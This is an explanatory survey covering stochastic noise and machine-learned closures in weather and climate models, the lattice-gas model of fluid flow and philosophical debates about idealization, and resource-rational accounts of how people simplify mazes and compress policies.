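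The neural networks matched the missing term's distribution more flexibly, and those with persistent noise gave slightly more accurate short forecasts than the cubic curve with noise. But all the networks reproduced the long-run distribution less accurately than that curve did, probably because small errors at each step accumulate. Kühbacher and colleagues caution that the long-run distribution in this system is close to a bell curve, which favours simple formulas. The persistence of the noise mostly determined whether the forecasts became uncertain at the right rate.

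### Random errors in a working forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began adding noise to its operational forecasts in 1998. Like most weather centres, it runs an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting points, and uses the spread between them to judge how uncertain the forecast is. If the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble, the spread should match the typical error of the ensemble's average. In practice the spread tends to be too small, so the ensemble understates the uncertainty.

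*Stochastic Parametrization and Model Uncertainty* (Palmer, Buizza and colleagues, 2009) describes how ECMWF randomly varied the output of its parametrizations, which supply a rate of change for temperature, humidity and wind at each step. ECMWF multiplied each rate by 1 + r, where r was a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 that stayed the same for several hours across an area of 10 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude. A later version used one smoothly varying pattern of r for all the quantities. Its values had a typical size of 0.5 and were correlated over six hours and about 500 kilometres. Very detailed simulations of clouds suggested that errors of this size were realistic.

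In tests over 40 starting dates, the later version brought the spread closer to the error everywhere and made the ensemble average more accurate in the tropics. But noise can also make a model worse. The original scheme tripled the frequency of very heavy rain in the tropics, defined as 40 millimetres in six hours. The model without noise had agreed well with satellite estimates of heavy rain, so many of the extra downpours were probably false. The later version reduced this problem. The researchers also had to switch off the noise in the lowest 300 metres of the atmosphere, where it made the model unstable.

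Noise can change a model's average climate even if the noise averages to zero. Suppose a storm forms only when a measure of instability exceeds 10, and then releases one unit of heat for each unit above 10. If the value in a grid box is always 9, no storm forms. If it is 7 half of the time and 11 the other half, the average is still 9, but storms release an average of half a unit of heat. Palmer, Buizza and colleagues call this nonlinear noise-induced rectification. It occurs whenever upward and downward fluctuations have unequal effects, so a model with the right fluctuations can have a more accurate average than one with none.

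The evidence that noise improved the average climate of ECMWF's model was mixed. In simulations of 16 northern winters, the strongest noise improved the large-scale circulation, and no version of the noise made it much worse. In seasonal forecasts with a simulated ocean, noise reduced excessive tropical rain but had little effect on most other persistent errors. It warmed the tropical sea by about 0.2°C after seven months, which improved forecasts that started in May but left those that started in November slightly too warm. Noise can correct a bias caused by missing fluctuations, but it won't reliably correct one caused by a wrong formula. Different models may have different errors in their formulas, which may be why an ensemble of several models did better for the first few months than an earlier noise scheme.

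### Deterministic closures make turbulence look too predictable

If small errors in the starting point already make an ensemble spread out, it may not also need noise at every step. Freitas and colleagues tested whether it does in a simplified model of turbulence, in which 40 numbers represent eddies of different sizes, each half as large as the last. They followed 1,024 runs from each of 256 starting points.

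In the full model, a tiny disturbance among the smallest eddies spread to larger and larger eddies and reached the largest ones within the time those take to turn over once. A single disturbance at the start produced nearly the same growth in uncertainty as continual disturbances.

The researchers then kept only the 15 largest sizes and trained a neural network to supply the effect of the next two. Uncertainty grew at almost the right rate when they added noise at every step, but much too late when they added it only at the first. Two other ways of disturbing the starting point also failed. A deterministic closure can therefore reproduce average behaviour well and still overstate how far ahead anyone can predict.

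The reason is that small eddies amplify errors fastest. In this model, an eddy half the size takes only 63% as long to turn over. The total time an error takes to spread from small eddies to large ones therefore stays below a fixed limit, however small the eddies where it starts. Lorenz drew a similar conclusion about the atmosphere in 1969. A model that omits the smallest eddies also omits the fastest error growth, and a single disturbance at the start can't replace the errors those eddies would have kept supplying.

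Nobody can yet run the same test on three-dimensional turbulence this intense, because it would take hundreds of thousands of fully detailed simulations. The noise in this experiment was also simpler than real small-scale motion, since its value at each moment did not depend on earlier values, and it only partly restored the growth of uncertainty. Still, two quite different closures gave the same result, and the explanation should apply to any chaotic system in which small scales disturb large ones.

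### Teaching a model how uncertain to be

Networks can also learn the noise. *Machine Learning for Stochastic Parameterization* (2019) describes an early attempt in the Lorenz system, which used a network to generate random samples of the missing term. Most early schemes learned to match the missing term one moment at a time, which doesn't guarantee that a forecast will stay accurate as it runs.

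Ephrati and Woodfield instead train the noise on whole stretches of forecast. They use the continuous ranked probability score, which is the average distance between the ensemble members and the truth, minus half the average distance between members. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true temperature is 10°C. If every member predicts 12°C, the score is 2. If half predict 8°C and half predict 12°C, each is still off by 2°C, but the score is 1. A very wide ensemble scores badly because its members are far from the truth. In the Lorenz system, this training gave better short forecasts than fitting the missing term directly.

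Researchers can use the same score to train models of the real atmosphere. In NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, a conventional solver calculates the large-scale motion of the air, and a neural network supplies the effects of clouds, radiation and small eddies. The researchers trained the two together on past weather, so the network learned corrections that work when the solver uses them repeatedly. Ephrati and Woodfield regard such models as strong practical evidence that training on short-term weather is a good way to tune parametrizations for climate.

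Other models have no solver. They learn from decades of past weather to predict a later state of the atmosphere directly from the current one. These end-to-end models have no separate parametrization, but their grids are still too coarse to show most clouds, so the same problem remains. If training minimises squared error and a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the best single forecast is half a storm in each. Training on an ensemble score, or generating random samples, avoids this blurring. But Freitas and colleagues cite an analysis that found popular AI weather models don't reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances. A model can therefore give accurate forecasts but still misrepresent how small errors spread.

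ECMWF has used an end-to-end model, AIFS, in its operational forecasts since February 2025, and added an ensemble version that July. It still runs its physical model alongside them. In November 2024, it switched that model's ensemble from perturbing rates of change to randomly varying individual quantities inside the parametrizations. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival that drew partly on NeuralGCM, a hybrid model.

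### Conditions unlike the training data

A weather forecast starts afresh every few hours from new observations, so small errors have little time to build up. A climate model has to run for decades without such corrections and predict conditions that nobody has observed. Dong, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Score-Based Stochastic Closure Modeling via Offline Indirect Learning and Online Data Assimilation*, compared hybrid and end-to-end models on two-dimensional turbulence when conditions changed. They chose models that were about equally accurate over the first 0.4 seconds, then made the fluid twice as viscous or stirred it at a smaller scale. After ten seconds, the errors were as follows, where 1 is the error of a forecast with no motion at all:

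| Model | Original conditions | Stirring at a smaller scale | Twice the viscosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse solver with no closure | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Coarse solver with learned stochastic closure | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| End-to-end, deterministic | 0.76 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| End-to-end, stochastic | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In the new conditions, the end-to-end models were about as bad as a forecast of no motion, or worse. The hybrid remained useful and kept the energy of the flow within about 4% of the correct value. A second hybrid, which was trained on direct examples of the missing term, also beat both end-to-end models in the new conditions, but not in the original ones.

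The solver has an advantage here because its equations include viscosity and stirring, so the researchers could change both directly. The end-to-end models received the new values as inputs but had trained with only one value of each, so they could not have learned the effect of a change. Training on a range of conditions would probably narrow the gap. The test also used only four starting points and ended after ten seconds, so it shows little about stability over long runs.

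NeuralGCM's climate simulations are consistent with these results. Given observed sea temperatures, it can follow the climate for several decades, although some long runs become unstable. It responds plausibly to slightly warmer seas, but its developers found that it does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. The solver's equations for how air moves still hold in a warmer world, but the network has learned how clouds behave in the present one. Nobody can observe a future climate in advance, but detailed simulations of clouds in warmer air could supply some of the missing training data.

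## A simplified gas that reproduces real fluid flow

A weather model can calculate how air moves without tracking molecules because the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of ordinary liquids and gases, contain only large-scale averages such as density, pressure and velocity. In 1986, physicists derived almost the same equations from an imaginary gas whose particles hop around a grid and behave very differently from real molecules. Everyone agrees on what is false about this lattice gas, which makes it a good test case for how a false model can predict and explain. Philosophers have since used it to debate that question.

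### From a square grid to a hexagonal one

Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau introduced the first fully discrete version in 1973. In *Lattice-gas models of phase separation*, Rothman and Zaleski explain that the three wanted to study questions in statistical physics, not to simulate flows in general. Each particle sits on a square grid, has one of four directions, and moves one site in that direction at every step. If exactly two particles meet head-on, they leave at right angles to their original path. In all other cases, particles pass straight through each other. No two particles at a site may have the same direction, so four bits are enough to describe a site.

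These rules conserve the number of particles and their total momentum, as the collisions of real molecules do. Averages over many sites give a density and a velocity that vary smoothly, as in a fluid. But Boghosian writes in *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* that the drag on an obstacle in this fluid depends on the obstacle's angle to the grid. This doesn't happen in water, which has no grid.

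Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau solved this problem in 1986 by giving each site six neighbours, at the corners of a hexagon. Six bits now describe a site. Two particles that meet head-on both turn by 60°, clockwise or anticlockwise with equal probability, and three particles that meet at 120° to each other also turn by 60°. If the flow is slow and varies little from one site to the next, the averages obey

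∂u/∂t + g (u·∇)u = −∇P + ν∇²u.

Here u is the velocity, P is proportional to the pressure and ν is the viscosity. The first term is the change in velocity at a fixed point, and the second arises because a moving fluid carries its own momentum along. The terms on the right are the push of the pressure and the smoothing effect of viscosity. These are the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density, except that g is 1 in a real fluid and less than 1 in the lattice gas.

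### Why six directions are enough

A fluid's pressure depends on how its particles' directions combine in pairs. If θ is the angle between the flow and a grid direction, the relevant quantity is the sum of cos²θ over all grid directions, which is the same for every direction of flow on both grids. Viscosity and the transport of momentum by the flow depend on products of four direction components, such as the sum of cos⁴θ:

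| Angle between the flow and a grid line | Sum of cos⁴θ, square grid | Sum of cos⁴θ, hexagonal grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2.25 |
| 15° | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 30° | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 45° | 1 | 2.25 |

On the square grid, the sum is twice as large along a grid line as along a diagonal, so the fluid flows differently in the two directions. On the hexagonal grid, the sum is the same in every direction. Boghosian explains why in general: in two dimensions, any such fourfold quantity that is unchanged by a 60° turn is the same in all directions. Being unchanged by a 90° turn doesn't guarantee this.

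No regular three-dimensional grid has enough symmetry. *Discrete Fluids* (1987), an account by one of the gas's inventors, describes how to get round this by adding a fourth dimension that the real fluid does not have. Each site in the four-dimensional grid has 24 neighbours, and a slice one site thick behaves like a three-dimensional fluid.

### Which details can go

The particles of the hexagonal gas have no size or shape, exert no forces at a distance and all move at the same speed. These simplifications hardly affect the form of the large-scale equations. *Cellular Automaton Fluids 1* (Wolfram, 1986) points out that in real fluids, too, changing how molecules interact may change the viscosity but not the form of the equations. Adding more types of collision to the lattice gas also changes only its viscosity. An agent that wants to predict a slow flow of water can therefore replace the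 details of its molecules with a density and a viscosity, both of which it can measure.

Other details have to stay. According to *Discrete Fluids*, the only ways to simplify the hexagonal gas further are to reduce the grid's symmetry, remove collision rules or break a conservation law, and each of these destroys the Navier–Stokes behaviour. Without three-particle collisions, for example, the gas conserves one quantity too many. A head-on collision replaces two particles moving in opposite directions along one grid line with two moving in opposite directions along another. If these are the only collisions, the difference between the numbers of particles moving forwards and backwards never changes for any of the three line directions. That makes three conserved quantities, but momentum in a plane has only two components. Three-particle collisions change these differences while leaving the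 total momentum the same. In simulations of flow past a plate, a stable pattern of vortices formed behind the plate only when the researchers included this rule.

The grid also causes an error that better symmetry can't remove. For the simplest hexagonal gas,

g = (3 − ρ)/(6 − ρ),

where ρ is the average number of particles per site. At one particle per site, g is 0.4, so a whirlpool drifts at only 40% of the speed of the current around it. In a real fluid it would drift with the current, because the laws of motion are the same for anyone moving at a steady speed. In the lattice gas they are not, because the grid is at rest. If the density is nearly constant, the modeller can correct the error by multiplying all velocities by g and rescaling the pressure.

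Within these limits the gas is accurate. Kadanoff, McNamara and Zanetti simulated flow along a channel in 1987. In theory, the speed follows a parabola that peaks in the middle of the channel, and their results matched this prediction to within the accuracy of the simulation.

The gas is also noisy. At one particle per site, the modeller has to average over more than 8,000 sites, or about 50,000 bits, to reduce chance variation in the density to 1%. A conventional solver stores a density as a single number, usually 64 bits long. In the early 1990s, most people who simulated simple fluids with lattice gases switched to the lattice Boltzmann method, which keeps the grid but stores the average number of particles moving in each direction instead of the particles themselves.

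### Falsehoods to remove later

In 1985, the philosopher Ernan McMullin described a common reason for using false assumptions and called the practice Galilean idealization. Galileo ignored air resistance to make falling bodies easier to study, and later scientists could add it back. On this view, a model's false assumptions are acceptable if scientists can eventually remove them or estimate their effects.

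Some of the lattice gas's falsehoods fit this description. For example, modellers can bring g up to 1 by letting particles move at several speeds. But making the particles behave like real molecules would take vastly more computing power and hardly improve predictions of slow flow in a channel. On a strict version of McMullin's view, an agent that could never run the more realistic model would never be entitled to rely on the simpler one.

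Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that this standard is too idealized. They use examples from physics to show that scientists can justify inferences from a model without reversing all of its idealizations. For instance, a lattice-gas modeller could slow the flow and check that the errors shrink as the theory predicts. An agent with limited resources can run such checks.

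William Wimsatt argued in 1987 that false models often lead to truer ones, because their errors can show what is missing. The history of the lattice gas partly supports this. The square grid's dependence on direction led physicists to the symmetry that a model of flow needs. The later lattice Boltzmann method predicts averages better than the lattice gas does, but it does not describe molecules better. It still has the grid, and it removes random fluctuations, which real fluids have, although at these scales they are much weaker than in the lattice gas.

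### Keeping only what makes a difference

Michael Strevens and Michael Weisberg offer another justification. A good explanatory model is accurate about the causes that make a difference to what it explains, and false only about factors that don't. Ignoring the shape of water molecules is then harmless, and even informative, because it shows that the shape doesn't matter. An agent with such a model knows the important causes, even though the model omits or misdescribes the rest.

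No molecule in water moves along a hexagonal grid, so the collisions that produce flow in the model are not among the causes of flow in water. But the relevant cause seems to be more abstract, since in both systems particles collide locally and conserve number and momentum. This doesn't show how anyone could know that the more abstract description is enough.

### Universality

In *Minimal Model Explanations*, Batterman and Rice (2014) argue that a model explains a system's large-scale behaviour if we can show that the details in which the two differ are irrelevant to that behaviour, and that shared features alone are not enough. Systems that behave alike because their differences are irrelevant belong to the same universality class. Physicists can show that two systems belong to the same class by using renormalization, in which they repeatedly replace groups of small parts with averages and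 see which differences remain.

As a simple example, we can score coin tosses as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, add the scores in pairs, divide each sum by √2, and repeat the process on the results. The variance stays at 1, but each round halves the excess kurtosis, one measure of how far a distribution's shape is from a bell curve. It starts at −2 and is about −0.002 after ten rounds. Dice rolls, measured from their average, approach a bell curve in the same way. An agent that cares only about totals over many rolls can therefore replace dice with coins, provided it matches the average and variance.

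The main example in Batterman's *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017) is the behaviour of materials near a critical temperature, such as the one at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Just below that temperature T_c, the magnetization is proportional to (T_c − T)^β. Boghosian gives β as about 0.33 for any three-dimensional system whose parts can point only up or down, and about 0.36 if they can point in any direction. In two dimensions, the up-or-down value is 1/8. β therefore depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetry, but not on most other details.

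For fluids, the features that survive are locality, conservation and symmetry. Wolfram, however, derives the fluid equations without renormalization. He assumes that collisions quickly bring each small region close to equilibrium and that averages change slowly from one region to the next. *Discrete Fluids* uses the same reasoning for real gases and for the lattice gas. It also presents an older derivation of the equations' form from conservation laws and smoothness that makes no reference to molecules. Batterman and Rice's conclusion about the lattice gas therefore has good support even without renormalization.

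### Lange's objections

Marc Lange criticised Batterman and Rice in 2015, and *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends them. Lange points out that if belonging to the same class lets the lattice gas explain water, it should also let water explain the lattice gas, which no scientist would accept. The defence is that Batterman and Rice are explaining a pattern found in many systems, and that the lattice gas is not the explanation. This answers the objection but concedes a lot, because if the mathematical argument explains the pattern, the lattice gas is just one more example of it.

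Lange also objects that membership of a class is a shared feature, so the account is of the kind that Batterman and Rice reject. According to the defence, it may be a shared feature, but citing it explains nothing without the argument for why other details don't matter. The disagreement seems fairly small, since both sides can accept that the lattice gas and water share conservation laws and large-scale symmetry. They differ over whether an explanation must also show that nothing else matters.

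Lange sees no reason why it must. He argues that if a symmetry explains how a fluid behaves, the explanation is not incomplete just because it doesn't say why the symmetry holds. The case for requiring the wider argument is that without it, the resemblance between model and fluid might be a coincidence. Leo Kadanoff and Jack Swift's grid model of 1968, for example, carried sound waves, as a real fluid does, but the waves died away at different rates in different directions. Anyone who had checked only for sound waves would have trusted the model too much. So we need the wider argument to know when to trust a model, but Lange seems to be right that an explanation can be complete without it.

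### Do the falsehoods do any work?

Rice (2018) argues in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* that idealizations often distort the whole system, so they are not isolated errors about irrelevant features. He therefore rejects dividing a model into true parts that do all the explaining and false parts that do none. Dividing the lattice gas this way would mean that conservation and symmetry explain the flow without any contribution from the grid. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* adds that a model and its target can show the same dependence of one quantity on another for drastically different reasons.

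Water flows alike in all directions because its molecules can move in all directions. Particles in the hexagonal lattice gas can move in only six, but the gas's large-scale equations have the same symmetry as water's because certain sums over those six directions happen to be equal whichever way the flow points. Other sums vary with the flow's direction. The sum of cos⁶θ, where θ is the angle between the flow and each of the six directions, is 2.06 for a flow along a grid line and 1.69 for one midway between two lines, so measuring small enough effects would still reveal the grid.

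Even so, the truth-based account can accommodate this example. It is true that both systems have large-scale equations with no preferred direction, and that statement doesn't refer to a grid. The false particles help people discover this truth and calculate particular flows, but they need not be part of the explanation. Rice is right that nobody can separate the true parts just by inspecting the model's rules, since finding them took a derivation. His argument is weaker if he means that they can't be separated at all.

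### Understanding and knowledge

Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that scientists should often neglect details even when they could include them, because too much information hides patterns. For example, a whirlpool would be hard to see in a complete list of molecular positions. But scientists can leave out details without asserting anything false, as when they map average velocities to show the whirlpool. Elgin's better argument is that many real regularities appear only under idealizing assumptions. The parabolic velocity profile in channel flow is exact only if the walls are perfectly smooth and parallel and the flow is perfectly steady.

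Elgin therefore holds that an agent can understand flow through a model that is not true. Her critics reply that understanding requires truth, and *The truth about better understanding?* defends a strict version of this view against her. Supporters of the strict version could say that the agent understands something true, namely that flow in real channels comes close to the parabola. Rice (2021), in *Understanding Realism*, takes the middle position that pervasively inaccurate models can still give true understanding. Martín-Villuendas (2025), in *Scientific Understanding*, argues that the usual truth-based view combines a thesis about knowledge with realism about the world, and that neither is tenable without the other.

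Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, argues that idealizations distance understanding from truth, but that this understanding still produces knowledge. In her view, science will always need idealizations because the causes of most things are too complex for limited minds to represent in full. Unlike Strevens, she allows scientists to idealize even a factor that makes a difference, if it is unimportant to their immediate aims. In the lattice gas, the pressure wrongly depends on the fluid's speed as well as its density. This error matters a great deal in fast flows, so scientists can ignore it when studying slow flow in a channel but not when studying shock waves.

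This is probably the most useful of these views for an agent with limited memory, because it doesn't require the agent to replace its model with a true one. The agent can know from the model that a slow flow in a channel is fastest in the middle, if the model is reliable for such flows, even though real fluids don't consist of particles that move in only six directions. By the standard of *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, an agent that can't say why its model works can use it to predict a flow but not to explain one. Such an agent might also fail to notice when a flow is outside the range where the model is reliable, and wrongly expect every whirlpool to move more slowly than the current carrying it.

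## What people leave out when they plan a route

Physicists can spend years checking what a simplified model of a fluid leaves out, but someone crossing a cluttered living room has at most a few seconds to decide which pieces of furniture matter. Psychologists have studied how well people make such choices by having them plan routes through mazes and then testing what they noticed.

### Resource rationality

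Behaviour is resource-rational if it is the best available once we count the costs of thinking and remembering. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best way for a particular brain to make a decision as the one that maximises

E[utility of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used],

where E denotes an average over what might happen. Only methods that this brain could actually carry out are in the running. Classical theories of rational choice have no second term, so by their standard anyone who stops thinking before finding the best option has made a mistake.

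The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people with limited time should often take the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If the second one always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, they can take it without looking at the other five. In 2003 the economist Christopher Sims proposed the theory of rational inattention, which treats attention as a channel with limited capacity and assumes that people use it as well as they can. The theory could explain why some consumers don't cut their spending as their bank balance falls, even though they could check the balance for free.

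Sims's theory treats all information as equally hard to process, but people tend to concentrate on a few variables and ignore the rest. Xavier Gabaix's 2014 model reproduces this pattern. His decision-maker attends to a variable only if it varies enough and affects the choice enough to justify the effort, and assumes a default value for everything else. Reverse water-filling similarly assigns no bits to quantities that vary too little.

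### Putting a value on a simplification

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, applied this approach to planning. In their experiments, people move a dot across an 11-by-11 grid to a goal. A cross-shaped wall always stands in the middle, and each maze adds its own set of obstacles. A simplification, or construal, is a subset c of those obstacles. The model's planner finds the best route through a maze that contains only the obstacles in c, then follows that plan in the real maze. The value of the simplification is

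value(c) = U(plan made with c) − |c|,

where |c| is the number of obstacles in c and U is the plan's payoff in the real maze. Each step costs one point.

Suppose the best route loses 14 points and a person can find it by considering only two of seven obstacles. This simplification has a value of −16, while considering all seven leads to the same route but has a value of −21. Ignoring an obstacle that blocks the planned route is much worse, because the dot stops there and the plan repeats the same instruction. The model discounts each later step by 1%, so a plan that gets stuck loses about 100 points.

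An obstacle can be relevant even if it is far from the best route. If it blocks a tempting short cut on the far side of the maze, a person who ignores it will go the wrong way. The model therefore predicts that people will notice this obstacle even if they never go near it.

Ho and colleagues calculated the value of every subset of a maze's obstacles, or 128 subsets for a maze with seven. They assumed that people choose a subset with a probability proportional to e^(value/0.1), so an advantage of one point makes a subset about 22,000 times as likely. The model's prediction of how aware people will be of an obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of all the subsets that include it.

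### What people noticed and remembered

The researchers analysed data from 825 people. In the first experiment, 161 people completed twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and the researchers rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1. When the model's prediction for an obstacle was one standard deviation higher, average awareness was 0.13 higher.

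In the second experiment, the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so the 162 participants had to plan the whole route in advance. On half the trials, the researchers interrupted them after two steps to ask for the ratings. The effect was only slightly smaller, at 0.11, so it doesn't depend on completing the route.

The third experiment used four mazes that each contained obstacles relevant to the plan but far from the best route. Half of the 156 people rated their awareness of the obstacles. The others saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction nearly doubled the odds of a correct answer.

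Another 346 people saw only the start and goal of a maze, and had to reveal the obstacles one at a time by moving the mouse over them. They tended to uncover the obstacles that the model picked out and to look at them for longer, a result that doesn't rely on memory.

People may also remember an obstacle because they looked at it or walked past it. To control for this, the researchers tested two new groups who did not have to plan. One group saw the mazes for as long as the planners had studied them, but was asked only to watch for a red dot. The other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along a planner's exact route. After allowing for what these groups remembered, the model still predicted the planners' answers. Its effect on correct recall hardly changed, but its effect on reported awareness fell by more than half. Looking and moving therefore seem to account for much of the reported awareness,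 and the recall test is better evidence that planning itself selects obstacles.

### Ten rival predictors

Ho and colleagues compared their model with ten other predictors. Two came from search algorithms that use the complete maze but examine promising routes first. If people planned this way, they would notice obstacles only as a by-product of searching. Two came from theories in which people represent a place by the places they are likely to visit next. The remaining six measured how far an obstacle was from landmarks or from the person's route, and when the person came closest to it.

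The researchers put all the predictors into one statistical model and removed each in turn. The table shows how much worse the fit became, measured by AIC, a score that also penalises extra predictors:

| What people did | Loss without the simplification model | Loss without the best rival | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated awareness, first experiment | 499 | 1,080 | Distance from the route taken |
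| Rated awareness just after planning | 204 | 244 | Distance from the best routes |
| Recalled which obstacle was present | 112 | 6 | Distance from the route taken |
| Rated awareness, mazes with distant relevant obstacles | 484 | 72 | Distance from the route taken |
| Uncovered obstacles, first set of mazes | 292 | 163 | Distance from the best routes |
| Uncovered obstacles, mazes with distant relevant obstacles | 181 | 94 | Overlap with the path through an empty maze |

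In the first set of mazes, distance from the route often predicted awareness better than the model did, probably because most relevant obstacles were near the route. When the researchers separated relevance from distance, distance explained very little of what people could recall. The search algorithms contributed little in most of the tests.

Ho and colleagues' model is good at ranking obstacles by how much attention they get, but a person who followed a rougher rule would notice many of the same ones. The evidence therefore does not establish their conclusion that people balance complexity and usefulness optimally.

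*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) extends the model from grids to driving. For example, an overtaking driver who thinks only about the car in front may plan to move into a lane that another car already occupies. The method infers what people are attending to from how they drive.

### Limiting how much actions depend on the situation

Once people have practised a task, they no longer need to plan and can respond to each situation as they have learned to. According to the theory of policy compression, there is a limit to how much those responses can depend on the situation. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure this dependence by policy complexity, the mutual information I(S;A) between the situation S and the action A. Policy complexity is zero for an agent that behaves the same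 way in every situation, however many situations it can tell apart.

Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in situation s, P(a) the overall frequency of that action, and Q(s,a) its average reward in that situation. The agent maximises

β × (average reward) − I(S;A),

with information in natural units. A larger β means that the agent will use more information to gain the same reward. Under the best policy, the agent can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another in the same situation. The quantity

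βQ(s,a) − ln[π(a|s)/P(a)]

must therefore be equal for all the actions it uses in situation s. Rearranging gives

π(a|s) = P(a) e^(βQ(s,a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability is its overall frequency times an exponential of its value. The overall frequencies depend in turn on the policy, so one finds both by repeated updating, as with the information bottleneck.

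Suppose an agent faces eight equally likely situations and has two actions, left and right, each of which is correct in four of them. Identifying the situation takes 3 bits, but acting perfectly takes only 1, because the agent only has to know which group of four it is in. With half a bit, it can still be right 89% of the time, as with the coin tosses. If a correct action earns a reward of 1, this corresponds to a β of about 2.1.

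Now suppose left is correct in six of the eight situations. With the same β, the agent again chooses correctly 89% of the time, but it needs only 0.31 bits. It goes left 36% of the time when it should go right, but goes right only 3% of the time when it should go left. The theory therefore predicts that an agent with limited capacity will fall back on its most common action. On this account, this habit is part of the best available policy.

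### Habits in a key-pressing task

Lai and Gershman tested this prediction online with 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, one picture appeared 60% of the time. When people pressed a wrong key for either of the other pictures, they chose the common picture's key more often than the other wrong key, which was equally unlikely to be rewarded. The effect was small, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations for the two pictures.

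In another task, two of the pictures each had two keys that always earned a reward, and one of these keys was also the right one for the third picture. People preferred the shared key by about 0.3 standard deviations, although both keys earned the same reward. A standard learning model, which treats each picture separately, predicts no preference.

The third task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. One key was best for two of the three pictures, and under time pressure people pressed it more often for the third picture as well. They did not press the second-best key significantly more often for the other two.

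A tendency to repeat familiar key presses could also produce the first two results, even if it saves no information. The rival learning models had no mechanism for time pressure, so they could not have predicted the third result. Differences between people provide better support. In the first two tasks, people with low policy complexity gained more reward from the condition that favoured the common key if they relied on that key more. People with high policy complexity showed no such pattern. People with more complex policies also took longer to respond in all three tasks, as expected if the brain needs more time to decode more bits.

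Most people earned less than the best possible reward for their policy complexity. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that this shortfall points to other sources of error, and that ordinary motor habits may be mixed in with the habits their theory explains. In 2025, *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* extended the theory to choices among many actions, where considering only a sample can reduce the load.

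### When tasks compete for capacity

An agent usually has more than one task, and limited capacity matters most when the tasks call for different actions. *Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) describes a corridor with two rewards. If both are to the right, the agent can collect them by always moving right, without any information about where it is. If they are on opposite sides, it needs 1 bit to know when to turn round.

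In simulations, an agent starts at the centre of a 3-by-3 grid, and a signal indicates which of two places contains the reward. When the places are on opposite edges, 1 bit of information is nearly enough for perfect performance, but performance falls steeply with less. When they are at adjacent corners, perfect performance takes more information, but the two routes have more in common, so an agent with very little capacity does better than it would with opposite edges. The limited agent concentrates on whichever place is easier to reach or more often contains the reward, and if the two are equally attractive, it moves towards each half the time.

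Turner and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward the agent loses. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between an ideal agent's choices and those of the limited agent's compressed policy, in natural units. If each step pays between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the loss is at most

√D / [√2 (1 − γ)²].

With γ = 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10 in total, and the upper limit on its loss reaches 10 when D is only 0.02. So the theorem is useful only for agents whose choices are already very close to ideal. Turner and colleagues note this weakness and give an alternative formula for agents with low capacity. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't show that people make the same compromises.

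An agent may also benefit from dividing up its goals differently. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, simulated an agent that wanders along a line. Each change to its habits was limited to 1 bit per step. When they moved its target further away, one such change was no longer enough to reach it. Their algorithm then added an intermediate goal, and the agent could reach the target after first adopting habits that served this goal. The agent had to distinguish outcomes more finely to keep each change in its behaviour simple.

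### Learning a deliberately simple model

These agents already know how much each action pays. An agent that still has to learn this can save effort by aiming for a simpler model from the start. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot trying to learn its surroundings exactly would have to master the laws of motion almost perfectly. They describe agents that learn a compressed version of the environment, chosen so that it gives nearly the right values for actions. Over K attempts of H steps each, the expected regret, meaning the reward lost compared with the best possible policy, is at most

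√(Γ K R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D.

Here D is the squared error the agent tolerates in those values, R(D) is the number of bits it must learn to stay within that error, and Γ is a constant. The first term is the loss from learning, which grows only as √K. The second is the loss from using an imprecise model, which the agent incurs on every attempt. The formula suggests that an agent should learn a rough model if it will face the task only a few times, and a more accurate one if it will face it often.

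### The regress objection

Choosing which obstacles to ignore seems to require considering all of them first. To find the best simplification of a maze, Ho and colleagues' program plans a route for each of the 128 subsets of obstacles, including the full set. Anyone who had planned with the full set would already know the best route and have no reason to simplify. Ho and colleagues say their procedure is not meant to describe how people think, and they leave open how people find good simplifications.

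Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution, development and learning have already solved most of these problems, so a person only has to apply a rule that works. This is a good answer for practised habits, but the people who solved Ho's mazes had not seen them before, so they would have needed a rule that works on unfamiliar mazes. They could have planned as though the maze were empty, added any obstacle that blocked the route, and planned again. The experiments with hidden obstacles make something like this plausible, because people tended to uncover the relevant obstacles without seeing the whole maze. Such a rule would sometimes include obstacles that turn out not to matter. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people will not be perfectly resource-rational, partly because they may need rules of thumb for choosing their rules of thumb.

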